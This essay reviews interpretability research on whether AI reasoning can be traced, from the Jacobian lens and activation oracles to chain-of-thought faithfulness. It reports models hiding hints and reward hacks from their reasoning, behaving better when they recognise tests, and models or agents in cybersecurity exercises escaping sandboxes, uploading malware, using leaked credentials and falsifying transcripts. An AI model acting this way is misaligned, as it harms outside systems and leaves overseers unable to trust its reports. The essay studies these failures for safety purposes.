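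At full size, Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, ahead of Llama 2 7B at 48.2% but behind Llama 3 8B at 60.0% and OLMo 2 7B at 67.3%. After instruction training, it averaged 33.6% on a different set of benchmarks, compared with 55.4% for Llama 3 8B. The other models came from other organisations and had 2 to 16 times as much training compute, as well as different data and designs, so these gaps don't isolate the concept layer's effect on performance.

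### Concepts that carry more than their names

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that a unit can predict a concept correctly and still carry other information. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. A trace would correctly report how much "sports" affected the answer, but a reader would not learn from it that gender was involved. This leakage is possible because a concept's strength can be any number between 0 and 1, so 0.7 and 0.9 can mean different things to the network under the same label.

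Training encourages leakage because any extra information a concept carries can improve the model's predictions. Early in training, Steerling's developers limited leakage by often replacing the predicted concepts with the correct labels, but they phased this out so that the model would learn to work without labels. They also penalised overlap between known and unknown concepts. Their measure of that overlap rose from 1.5 to 2.9 during instruction training, and it wouldn't detect gender hidden inside "sports". Almudévar and colleagues propose a more direct remedy, which penalises any information in a unit that isn't relevant to its concept.

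Tests of the labels by intervening on the model had mixed results. At first, roughly a third of concepts, the less common ones, never became active, however hard the developers pushed the model towards them. After extra training to respond to such pushes, the model scored 1.15 out of 2 on a combined measure of relevance and fluency. The earlier version had scored 1.16 when the prompt just named the concept.

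### Single-purpose neurons and experts

Some changes make neurons easier to read at little apparent cost, as newer architectural features did for InceptionV1. In "Softmax Linear Units" (2022), Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic changed the function that MLP neurons apply, so that strongly active neurons suppress weak ones:

$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i\,\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

With four neurons, the activation function turns a single input of 4 among zeros into 3.8, but turns four inputs of 1 into only 0.25 each. This discourages the network from spreading a feature thinly over many neurons. With this function, the share of neurons for which people could quickly suggest a clear meaning rose from 35% to 60%, though by less in the largest models. The function hurt performance until the researchers added a rescaling step after it, and they suspected this step let the network bring back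 some of the thinly spread features.

Others have divided the MLP layers into many small experts, hoping each will do one job. In "Monet" (2024), Jungwoo Park and colleagues gave each layer 262,144 experts. To save memory, they built each expert by pairing one of 512 first halves with one of 512 second halves, which gives 512 × 512 = 262,144 combinations. Their largest model had 4.1 billion parameters, and they reported performance close to that of ordinary models of the same size. Switching off the experts associated with one subject mainly harmed the model's knowledge of that subject. But 512 experts share each half, so the experts aren't fully separate.

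### Curves in place of weights

Barez and colleagues also list Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs) among the designs meant to be interpretable. In a KAN, each connection has a learned curve instead of a single weight, and the units only add:

$$x_j = \sum_i \varphi_{ji}(x_i)$$

A KAN can multiply two positive numbers, for example, by computing $ab = e^{\ln a + \ln b}$ with two logarithm curves, an addition and an exponential curve. Someone who plots the curves may recognise them and write down the formula.

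Ziming Liu and colleagues introduced the design in "KAN: Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks" (2024). On a problem about classifying mathematical knots, a KAN with about 200 parameters was right 81.6% of the time, compared with 78% for an earlier network with about 300,000. However, KANs usually took about ten times as long to train as ordinary networks with the same number of parameters. In "KAN or MLP: A Fairer Comparison" (2024), Runpeng Yu and colleagues compared KANs with ordinary networks that had the same number of parameters or used the same amount of computation. KANs were better at representing formulas but worse on images, sound and text. Larger KANs also lose much of their readability, because they contain too many curves for a person to recognise.

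## Reasoning reported in words

No part of Steerling's computation could be described in words until it had been trained with a library of labelled concepts. Ordinary large models write out a chain of thought before they answer, without that special training, and newer tools translate a model's activations into text. The difficulty with both kinds of text is finding out whether they describe what the network did.

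### Written steps and their unwritten causes

If a model can multiply two long numbers only by writing out the steps, the partial products it writes help cause the answer, and changing one will usually change the result. But the network produces each word in a full pass, and the text doesn't record what happened during that pass. A model that writes "option B seems most plausible" may answer B because of that sentence, but it may have written the sentence because of something it never mentions.

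Lindsey and colleagues used an attribution graph to find a clear case of written reasoning that didn't match the model's computation. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round down, and told it that they had got 4 by hand. Haiku wrote that the cosine was about 0.8 and that the answer was therefore 4. The real cosine is about 0.755, which gives 3. According to the graph, Haiku had got 0.8 by working backwards from the suggested 4, so each line of its working follows from the one before, but in the reverse order of the computation.

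### The hint experiments

In "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often such omissions happen. They gave models each multiple-choice question twice, with and without a hint about the answer. Some hints were innocent, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A, while others gave the model an improper advantage, such as an answer obtained through unauthorised access. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned using the hint, and they adjusted for answers that would have changed by chance.

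Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. For the improper hints, the rates were 20% and 29%. Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it omitted the hint (about 2,060 tokens) than when it disclosed it (about 1,440), so the models weren't leaving hints out to save space. In a separate test, the researchers trained models in six environments where an unintended trick earned full marks. The models learned to use the trick on over 99% of prompts, but in five of the environments they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

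However, a model can use these hints without any written working, by simply copying "A" from the prompt, so the experiment tests the chain of thought on a task that hardly requires it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated the experiment in August 2025 with clues so complicated that models had to work them out in writing. The models nearly always showed that they were using the clues. In "When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors" (2025), Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind similarly found that models could learn to disguise reasoning that they needed to write down, but only with a lot of help, such as detailed strategies written by people.

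Many researchers now measure monitorability, which is how well a reader (usually another model) can predict a model's behaviour from its written reasoning. In "Monitoring Monitorability" (2025), Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI scored it by multiplying the share of bad cases that a monitor catches by the share of good cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% would score 0.72. They found that models that reasoned at greater length were generally easier to monitor. A chain of thought can score well and still omit many causes of the model's behaviour, as long as it includes the one the monitor is looking for.

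If written reasoning is most reliable when a model needs it to solve a problem, it should become less reliable as models do more reasoning without writing it down. Recent models are moving in that direction. Claude Mythos 5.2 solves more problems without written reasoning than earlier Claude models, and GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's. A reader of their chains of thought therefore sees less of the computation than before, though neither result means that these models are hiding anything.

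### The Jacobian lens

Tools that read activations could recover some of this unwritten reasoning. In July 2026 Anthropic introduced one, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For any layer and position, it lists the words that the activations there tend to make the model write, immediately or later.

Suppose someone slightly changes one number in the residual stream. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the numbers in the final layer, both at the same position and at later ones. A Jacobian is a table of these effects, with an entry for each pair of numbers. The lens averages it over many positions in 1,000 prompts:

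$$J_\ell = \operatorname*{mean}_{s \ge t}\ \frac{\partial f_s}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $f_s$ is the final layer's stream at position $s$, which is either $t$ itself or a later position. The average is meant to capture what an activation generally disposes the model to write, whatever one particular prompt does with it. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by this table and then convert the result into word probabilities, just as the model does after its last layer:

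$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

$W_U$ is the model's matrix for scoring tokens, and "norm" is a rescaling step. The logit lens, an older tool, leaves out $J_\ell$, which amounts to assuming that a direction means the same thing in every layer.

For example, take a stream of two numbers, in which the final layer uses the first number for "spider" and the second for "wall". Suppose a middle layer stores them the other way round, and later layers swap them and double the spider signal. If the middle layer holds (0.1, 0.9), then

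$$J_\ell h_\ell = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.1 \\ 0.9 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.8 \\ 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the Jacobian lens correctly puts "spider" first. The logit lens would read the unconverted numbers and put "wall" first.

Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answers 49 when given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". In a readout of its layers, 21 reaches the top of the list at around layer 71, on a scale where the last layer is 100. The number 42 follows about eight layers later, and 49 comes first only in the final layers. The model never writes 21 or 42, but they are the intermediate results a person would write down, in the right order.

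### Swapping one word for another

A word on the list might only accompany the computation without playing any part in it. To test this, the researchers exchanged one word's direction for another's. If the columns of $V$ are the lens directions for the two words, the swap is

$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

where $c$ gives the amount of each direction in the activation, $V^{+}$ is the matrix that extracts those amounts, and $\sigma$ exchanges them. An activation with 3 units of "spider" and 0.2 of "ant" ends up with 0.2 and 3, and everything else in it stays the same.

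Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. When the unspoken step, "spider", is replaced with "ant", the model answers 6. Across 50 questions with one unspoken step, such replacements produced the answer that fit the new word 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

The direction for "spider" might also contain a little of "8", in which case the swap could have changed the answer directly rather than through the animal. If so, swapping the animals and swapping the numbers should take effect at the same depth. In Sonnet, swapping the intermediate word took effect about 17% of the network's depth earlier. The model therefore seems to use the animal before it has computed the number of legs.

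The researchers also built a representation of each unspoken step without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply the same thing. A sparse combination of lens directions accounted for only 10–15% of the variance in these representations. Swapping only that part changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers also prevented the swap from altering the lens part. This is strong evidence that the words matter for questions of this kind.

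The model can also use one direction to answer several kinds of question. Replacing "France" with "China" changed Sonnet's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to those for China. But across 16 question types, the swap worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. It usually failed when the original word was only weakly present.

### What happens without these directions

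To test how much depends on the lens directions in general, the researchers removed the ten strongest at every position across a band of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was about to write, so that they wouldn't just block its answer.

With the widest band, Sonnet's accuracy on questions with an unspoken step fell almost to zero. It also did much worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at summarising, translating, completing analogies and decoding a simple cipher. But it could still classify the sentiment of a passage, answer multiple-choice questions and find facts in a text about as well as before. Its performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. This supports the idea that a model can use a chain of thought to do work it would otherwise do silently.

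The lens can also display a word that the model isn't using for the task. The researchers gave Sonnet passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French". When they asked for the language, it answered French, and when they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish, although "Spanish" had appeared in the readout just as often. *J-Space*, an explainer on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, interprets this as two routes for using the same fact, only one of which the swap disrupts. So a trace that listed "Spanish" among the causes of the continuation would be wrong, and a reader couldn't detect the error from the trace.

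Other computations don't appear in the list. When Sonnet continues a text with lines of fixed width, it has to track the line's length, but no numbers appear in the readout. If someone asks for the length, numbers appear, and swapping them changes the answer.

### Limits and improvements

Each lens direction belongs to a single token, so a concept such as "prompt injection" can appear only as two separate words. Some concepts may have no suitable word. Readouts from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and the researchers don't know whether this is because those layers contain nothing the model could put into words or because the lens fails to read them. In the middle layers, around 25 directions are active at once. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that they account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity.

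A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" also doesn't show how the model connected them. The lens finds intermediate values, whereas a trace must also include the operations that turned one value into the next. Comparing layers, as in the arithmetic example, can recover some of the order, and swaps can test it. But someone has to choose the swap, and a list of words contains no rule to check.

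*J lens: a failed replication on GPT-2*, a LessWrong post, reports that the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens in all 11 layers tested. The first attempt used only 30 text sequences, but refitting the lens on 150 changed little. GPT-2 is far smaller than the Claude models, and Anthropic's researchers hadn't established how the lens behaves in small models. The result doesn't invalidate the swap experiments in Claude, but it is a good reason to test the lens on each new model.

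In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described a refinement called the J++ lens in *Circuits Updates*. The original lens weights every position equally, including some with very noisy effects. The new version sorts each layer's activations into clusters, fits a separate Jacobian to each cluster, and learns how to combine them. In practice, this mostly discards the clusters that give poor readouts. The J++ lens also calculates the effects differently and filters out spurious words. It found the intermediate steps in the researchers' tests more reliably, but it still produces a list of single words.

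### Asking questions about activations

An activation oracle can answer in whole sentences. It is a language model trained to take another model's activations as part of its input and answer questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, put placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt and added an activation $v$ to the oracle's own stream $h$ at each one:

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

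The scaling makes every added activation as large as the stream it joins. The oracle learned from about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests to predict the words just before or after the activations.

The main tests used secrets that did not appear in the prompt. In one, models had been trained to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. Since the oracle was not trained on activations from these models, this is evidence that it can extract information from them. But about four in five of its answers were wrong, and the wrong answers gave no indication of uncertainty.

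A correct answer can also mislead, because an activation often contains enough information for the oracle to reconstruct the surrounding text and answer from that, as any reader could. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to reduce this problem with new training questions. They had a language model split a chain of thought in two and write a question about the later part that would be hard to answer from the earlier text alone. The oracle had to answer it from the activations of the earlier part.

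Together with other changes, such as reading five layers at once, this raised a benchmark score from 0.244 to 0.435, where zero is chance. The score for avoiding invented details rose from about 69% to 85%, but Bauer and colleagues report that their oracles still invent things frequently. Asking the same question ten times helps. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time in their setup. When they kept only answers on which at least eight of ten attempts agreed, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of cases produced such an answer.

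### Descriptions that have to rebuild the activation

People can train an oracle only on questions whose answers they already know. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by judging a description on whether another model can rebuild the activation from it. One copy of the language model, the verbaliser, turns an activation $h$ into a text $z$. Another copy, the reconstructor $R$, sees only the text and tries to recover the activation. Training reduces

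$$\text{loss} = \lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

by correcting the reconstructor directly and rewarding the verbaliser for texts that lead to good reconstructions.

This loss does not require $z$ to be readable, and some early runs without preparatory training drifted into garbled text. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude, and penalised the verbaliser for moving too far from its starting point. The finished systems explained 60–80% of the variance in the activations. Rewording the descriptions or translating them into French reduced this only slightly, so the systems don't seem to rely on a private code.

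In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a reward formula that favoured even ones. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but descriptions of its activations mentioned it. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions from one position, rebuilt the activation from each version, and added the difference to the model. Opus then gave odd numbers much more often. This links the descriptions to the model's behaviour, although the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and didn't recur through Anthropic's public interface.

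The method can also detect a model's unspoken suspicion that a task is a test. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), descriptions mentioned this suspicion on 26% of problems from a popular coding benchmark and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. But the method can miss suspicion too. In a test of whether Opus would resort to blackmail, the descriptions mentioned suspicion less often than the model did in writing. Even descriptions of tokens next to such a written statement did not mention it.

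Many details in the descriptions are false. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at neighbouring positions. Deleting a true claim generally harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual errors.

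These checks work because a reader can compare the claims with the passage. Readers can't check a claim about the model's reasoning this way, and the verbaliser, a capable language model, could add inferences of its own. If an activation contained only "Dallas" and "state", the verbaliser might write "Texas" because it knows where Dallas is. Its description would then wrongly attribute that inference to the network.

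### How the words fare on the six tests

| Test | Chain of thought | Jacobian lens | Oracles and natural language autoencoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable steps | Yes | Single words, mostly readable | Yes |
| Explicit links | Stated, but not always the real ones | No | No |
| Faithfulness | Partial, best when the model needs the text | Partial, with some words confirmed by swaps | Partial, with many invented details |
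| Uniqueness | No, since different causes can lie behind the same text | Not established | No, since repeated attempts differ |
| Completeness | No | No | No |
| Brevity | Usually | For a few positions | For a few positions |

The length of an explanation in words depends on how much of the computation it covers. A natural language autoencoder writes up to about 500 tokens, or roughly a page, to describe each activation. Describing one layer's activations across a 1,000-token answer could take about 1,000 pages, and adjacent pages would repeat and contradict each other.

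Another method can sometimes supply the missing links. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a case in which Opus 4.6 had to use a calculation tool that they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. The researchers used these descriptions to decide what to look for in an attribution graph. The graph showed that features for numbers ending in 91 were already active on the original question, and that the final answer was linked more strongly to the question than to the tool's result.

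## Whether tracing can reach frontier models

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needed three things to trace one answer from Claude Opus 4.6: text descriptions to show where to look, an attribution graph to supply the links, and a calculation whose right answer they already knew. Frontier models, the most capable at a given time, now work for hours on tasks that can take more than a thousand steps.

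Some researchers expect tracing to keep up as models grow, because AI systems can do most of the work. Their case depends on four premises: a network's units are readable, the links that matter are few enough to follow, AI can label the units and trace the links, and programs can check the results. If all four are true, tracing a larger model mainly requires more computing power.

### From readable units to a bill for compute

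The premise about readable units has the best support, including Cammarata's neuron audits. But labels based on ordinary text may be wrong when a model does something unusual, which is when people most want a trace. As testingthewaters recalls, one of the field's founding papers expressed the hope that interpretability might even anticipate problems in models nobody had built yet. Researchers could partly address the labeling problem by not fixing the labels in advance. After an incident, AI agents could study how the same neurons behave on the transcript in question and on variations of it. That would help explain the incident, but not predict it.

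It is harder to argue that the links are few enough. In the Gemma 3 family, inneratom-ai found that a 100-fold increase in parameters raised the number of neurons needed per token 20.5-fold. If $P$ is the number of parameters and $n$ the number of neurons needed, that corresponds to

$$n \propto P^{0.66}$$

On this trend, a model with a trillion parameters would need about 3 million neurons for every token. This is a crude extrapolation from one family of models, and it doesn't apply directly to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their neurons on each token. The usual reply is that explaining one choice doesn't require all those neurons. Six neurons had most of the influence on Llama's use of "an", and six groups were enough for the question about Dallas, but both are very simple behaviours.

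Automated interpretability, the use of AI for labelling and tracing, has improved quickly. Patel and colleagues paid cents for work that takes a researcher an hour or two. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave AI agents the larger job of finding out what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately made misaligned. Agents with natural language autoencoders did better than agents without them, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data. Researchers could check the answers because they had planted the problem, but a problem that arises by accident may be harder to find.

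Automated tools also make mistakes that are easy to miss among millions of labels. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that seemed to respond to several unrelated things. In many of those cases it was detecting that "boat" would come next, but the tool examined only the preceding text. Average scores can hide such mistakes. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind warn against scoring labels on features picked at random, because a feature that is active all the time then counts no more than a rare one. Suppose the labels for 99 rare features each score 0.9, while the label for one common feature, which accounts for half of all activations, scores 0.1. The plain average is 0.89, but the average weighted by activations is 0.5.

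The remaining problem is checking the traces. AI agents could write 43 million lines of Lean because a small program decides whether each step is valid, but nobody has such a program for traces of a network. The scores researchers use instead can rank the worse of two circuits higher, and agents that search harder for a high score will find more ways to exploit its flaws. Interventions are a better check, since a program can predict the network's answer after a change, make the change and compare the results without human help. Palumbo and colleagues measured an error rate for every step of their 2-SAT network in roughly this way, but they could define each step exactly, as a clause or an assignment. There is no agreed list of such steps for a model deciding whether an email is a scam, so someone first has to propose steps precise enough to test.

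If the premises held, tracing would cost little. At an assumed price of one dollar per neuron, labelling the 1.3 million neurons of the largest Gemma 3 model would be a one-time cost of $1.3 million. At Patel and colleagues' price of 5 to 60 cents per graph, sorting the features behind every token of a 1,000-token answer would cost $50 to $600. Those prices come from a small model, but even prices 100 times higher would be affordable for an important investigation. The argument's weak point is the lack of a reliable check, because without one, more compute produces more traces whether or not they are right.

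### A simple probe against a sparse autoencoder

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders. Smith and colleagues then tested whether the method helped with a practical task that can be defined without mentioning interpretability. They chose detecting harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B, including jailbreaks, which are worded to get round a model's refusals.

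They compared two kinds of detector. A linear probe takes the whole list of numbers $h$ at one position in the residual stream and multiplies each number by a learned weight. A sparse probe uses only $k$ features from an autoencoder, so a reader can look up what each of them stands for:

$$\text{linear: } s = w \cdot h + b \qquad\qquad \text{sparse: } s = \sum_{i \in S} w_i f_i + b, \quad |S| = k$$

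Here $s$ is the detector's score, $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $S$ is the chosen set of features. The researchers thought the sparse probe might handle unfamiliar prompts better, because its few features would give it less chance to learn accidental patterns.

They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and ran the hardest test on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks they had kept out of training. Some of the test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to list synonyms for the key words in a dangerous question.

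The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe with a single feature couldn't fit its training data. A sparse probe with about 20 features could, and it did well on similar prompts, but it was distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions did significantly worse on the unfamiliar prompts than the one trained on the real activations, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost information about harmful intent.

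The autoencoder did help in one way. It exposed accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts, such as a tendency to end in brackets, and the team removed them. Removing them probably made the linear probe look better than it otherwise would have. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results with simpler methods when looking for such flaws.

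The better-performing probe is also harder to read. Its direction may mix many concepts, and its score doesn't show how Gemma reached any answer. The experiment is good evidence that current dictionaries miss something useful, but it doesn't test whether anyone could trace how Gemma handles a harmful request. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the autoencoder could be working as intended.

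### Google DeepMind and Anthropic change course

Smith and colleagues didn't think this result alone was enough to change direction, but other groups had found similar weaknesses when they used sparse autoencoders to steer models or remove knowledge from them, so the team cut back its work on the method. In December 2025 it announced a broader change. Nanda, Engels and colleagues write in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that near-complete reverse engineering still feels far out of reach. They now prefer problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe, and they measure progress on "proxy tasks", which give objective results today and resemble the problems they expect to face later.

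Their experience with autoencoders was a large part of the reason. For months they had improved the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error without knowing how useful a given improvement was. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the same week, Nanda says sparse autoencoders are useful when researchers don't know what is going on in a model and want hypotheses. He says probes and steering vectors do better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

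The team didn't claim that the ambitious goal was impossible or that everyone should abandon it. Nanda seems more pessimistic. In his introduction to an interview, Robert Wiblin reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision for the field is probably dead and sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

Anthropic's team announced its own change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey explains that over the past year the team has moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its activations into text is turning out to be tractable. Anthropic now runs monitors based on these translation tools in production, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

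Urgency also influenced the decision. Models have attacked real systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, and Anthropic wants to know why. The models' written reasoning may also become a poorer guide to why they act as they do more of their thinking without writing it down. A method that might produce full traces in ten years doesn't help much in investigating last month's incident, so both announcements are better evidence about what is possible soon than about what is possible in the long run.

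### The case for staying ambitious

Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on sparse models, defended the ambitious goal in December 2025, speaking personally and not for OpenAI's interpretability team. Gao compares a mechanistic account of a model to a debugger. Programmers can look for a fault by adding commands that print individual values, but this gives them only a few clues at a time. A debugger shows the program's whole state, and often reveals that several of their assumptions were wrong. Gao thinks a mechanistic account would do the same for a model, especially where different explanations predict the same behaviour. For example, a model may behave well because training gave it good aims or because it expects a test, and its outputs alone may not distinguish the two.

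Gao also expects deep understanding to last longer. Future systems may differ a great deal from current ones, and a probe has to be retrained for each new model, while knowledge of how networks organise their computation might carry over. This is plausible, but so far researchers have gained such knowledge mostly from small networks, and even in the well-studied case of addition modulo 113, they disputed the intermediate steps for years.

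Cammarata, at Goodfire, is optimistic for a different reason. If neurons are readable, researchers don't need substitutes such as sparse autoencoders, and AI agents can test and revise explanations on the network itself. Cammarata describes the retrained InceptionV1 as the first non-trivial network that seems mostly understood.

DeepMind's negative results don't count directly against this programme, since Goodfire wants to work without sparse autoencoders. But researchers could fairly test it the same way, by repeating the harmful-intent experiment with 20 neurons in place of 20 autoencoder features and checking whether the detector worked on unfamiliar jailbreaks.

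Others object to how the pragmatic approach measures success. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, argues that if researchers judge each method against simple alternatives that ignore a model's internals, they will keep the methods that beat those alternatives rather than the ones that produce understanding. It adds that natural language autoencoders fail both as explanations and as monitors, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the description may be invented. One commenter on DeepMind's announcement doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance how their theories would be useful. Another replied that the great majority of progress comes from incremental work. Both can be right, since a field with hundreds of researchers can pursue more than one approach.

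### A released model that recognised its tests

The pragmatic camp's favourite example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The researchers had to find out whether the model behaved better or was just better at recognising tests.

They recorded its activations on prompts that described a test and on prompts that described a real user. The difference between the two gives a direction for "this is a test", which they subtracted while the model took the alignment tests:

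$$v = h_{\text{test}} - h_{\text{real}}, \qquad h' = h - \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the model then misbehaved at a rate of roughly 8%.

This showed that the perfect score depended at least partly on the model's recognition of the tests. But 8% may not be the true rate, because the subtraction removed only some of that recognition and may have altered other things in the model. The researchers also didn't learn how Sonnet identifies a test or how that leads it to act differently. In Nanda's view, subtracting one list of numbers from another worked here, and ambitious reverse engineering didn't help at all.

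### Whether Claude Mythos 5 believed its own account

A more recent investigation shows how much harder it is to establish why a model did something during a long task. In a 2026 cybersecurity exercise, Claude Mythos 5 was told to break into a fictional company and was wrongly told that it had no internet access. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model entered a security company's database using credentials that one of them leaked. Its chain of thought described the internet as a simulation throughout.

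In July, Anthropic largely took those statements at face value. After a longer investigation, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on what the model wrote. The question for interpretability was whether the model's activations matched the text.

Most of the useful evidence came from outside the model. The investigators showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident by itself, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so for only about 1% of its actions. The investigators also returned to the point just before the model committed to the upload and added more signs that the internet was real. The share of continuations that mentioned this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still went ahead roughly 45% of the time, about the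 same as before. Telling it outright that the host was live on the public internet did stop it from uploading the package by its original route.

To look inside the model, the researchers used natural language autoencoders and a "template lens", which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. The lens picked up words of doubt, such as "perhaps", at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, versus 8.2% in matched sentences. In 44 of the 234 actions (19%) where the model explicitly called the environment a simulation, the autoencoder's descriptions indicated that it was real, though the surrounding text expressed no such doubt.

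Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own and only weak evidence that the model's statements didn't fully reflect its internal state. That seems right, because the difference between 11.6% and 8.2% is small, and the 19% is hard to interpret without knowing how often such descriptions appear when an environment really is simulated. In another test, descriptions of the model's answers to follow-up questions included phrases such as "building a justification for continuing", but these may only have summarised the text, since the model was writing out reasons to continue.

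Neither tool shows what led to the upload, but the investigators learned more about that by editing the transcript. They inserted a reminder of which systems were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. A few turns of the model's own activity could apparently outweigh the reminder. The investigators call this a momentum effect, and found the same pattern in the two other incidents they studied in depth. They couldn't find a single root cause in training for the biased way the model read its evidence.

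Another case followed in October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) is about tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

Investigators can't always examine a model's internals. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped from their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) reviewed the published reports and found no sign that anyone had read the model's activations. Outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, and the agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of those METR evaluated. The investigators couldn't query the main model, and OpenAI told them that its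 own researchers couldn't either. Better tracing methods would not have helped much without access to the model.

### Amodei's target for 2027

In a 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. That goal doesn't require full traces, just as a doctor can detect most fractures with an X-ray without understanding how bone grows.

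With 2027 a few weeks away, interpretability hasn't reached the goal of detecting most of a model's problems. Anthropic's auditing before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as Mythos 5's, and its interpretability team doesn't yet trust its activation monitors as a main defence. Progress since the essay includes tools that can detect when a model suspects a test but doesn't say so, and monitors that run in production. But it is hard to measure whether tools detect most problems, because nobody has a complete list of the problems a model has. Researchers can measure how often tools find planted problems, like the one in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' auditing benchmark, but this doesn't show how many unknown problems the same tools would miss.

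### Full traces, single decisions and alarms

How close researchers are to tracing a frontier model depends on whether people want to trace its full computation, trace one decision, or be alerted when certain kinds of thought occur.

Researchers are not close to a full trace of a frontier model, and the two largest developers to have pursued one have turned to other work. Even if AI agents produced a full trace, it would be too long for people to read, and researchers have no tool to check it for them the way Lean checks formal proofs.

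Whether a single decision can be traced depends on how much text it involves. Researchers can already trace some short answers in commercial models and confirm the main links by intervention. The decisions that matter most in an incident are much harder to trace. Mythos 5's exercise ran to almost 1,900 actions, and the experiment with reminders suggests that what the model did at one moment depended on several turns of its own earlier activity. A graph would have to follow attention across a very long text, which is where current graphs do worst. A more realistic aim would be to trace one sentence, such as the model's statement that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated, and compare that trace with one from a copy of the model that read the same evidence correctly. Anthropic has published the transcript for others to study, but only people with access to the weights could make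 such a trace.

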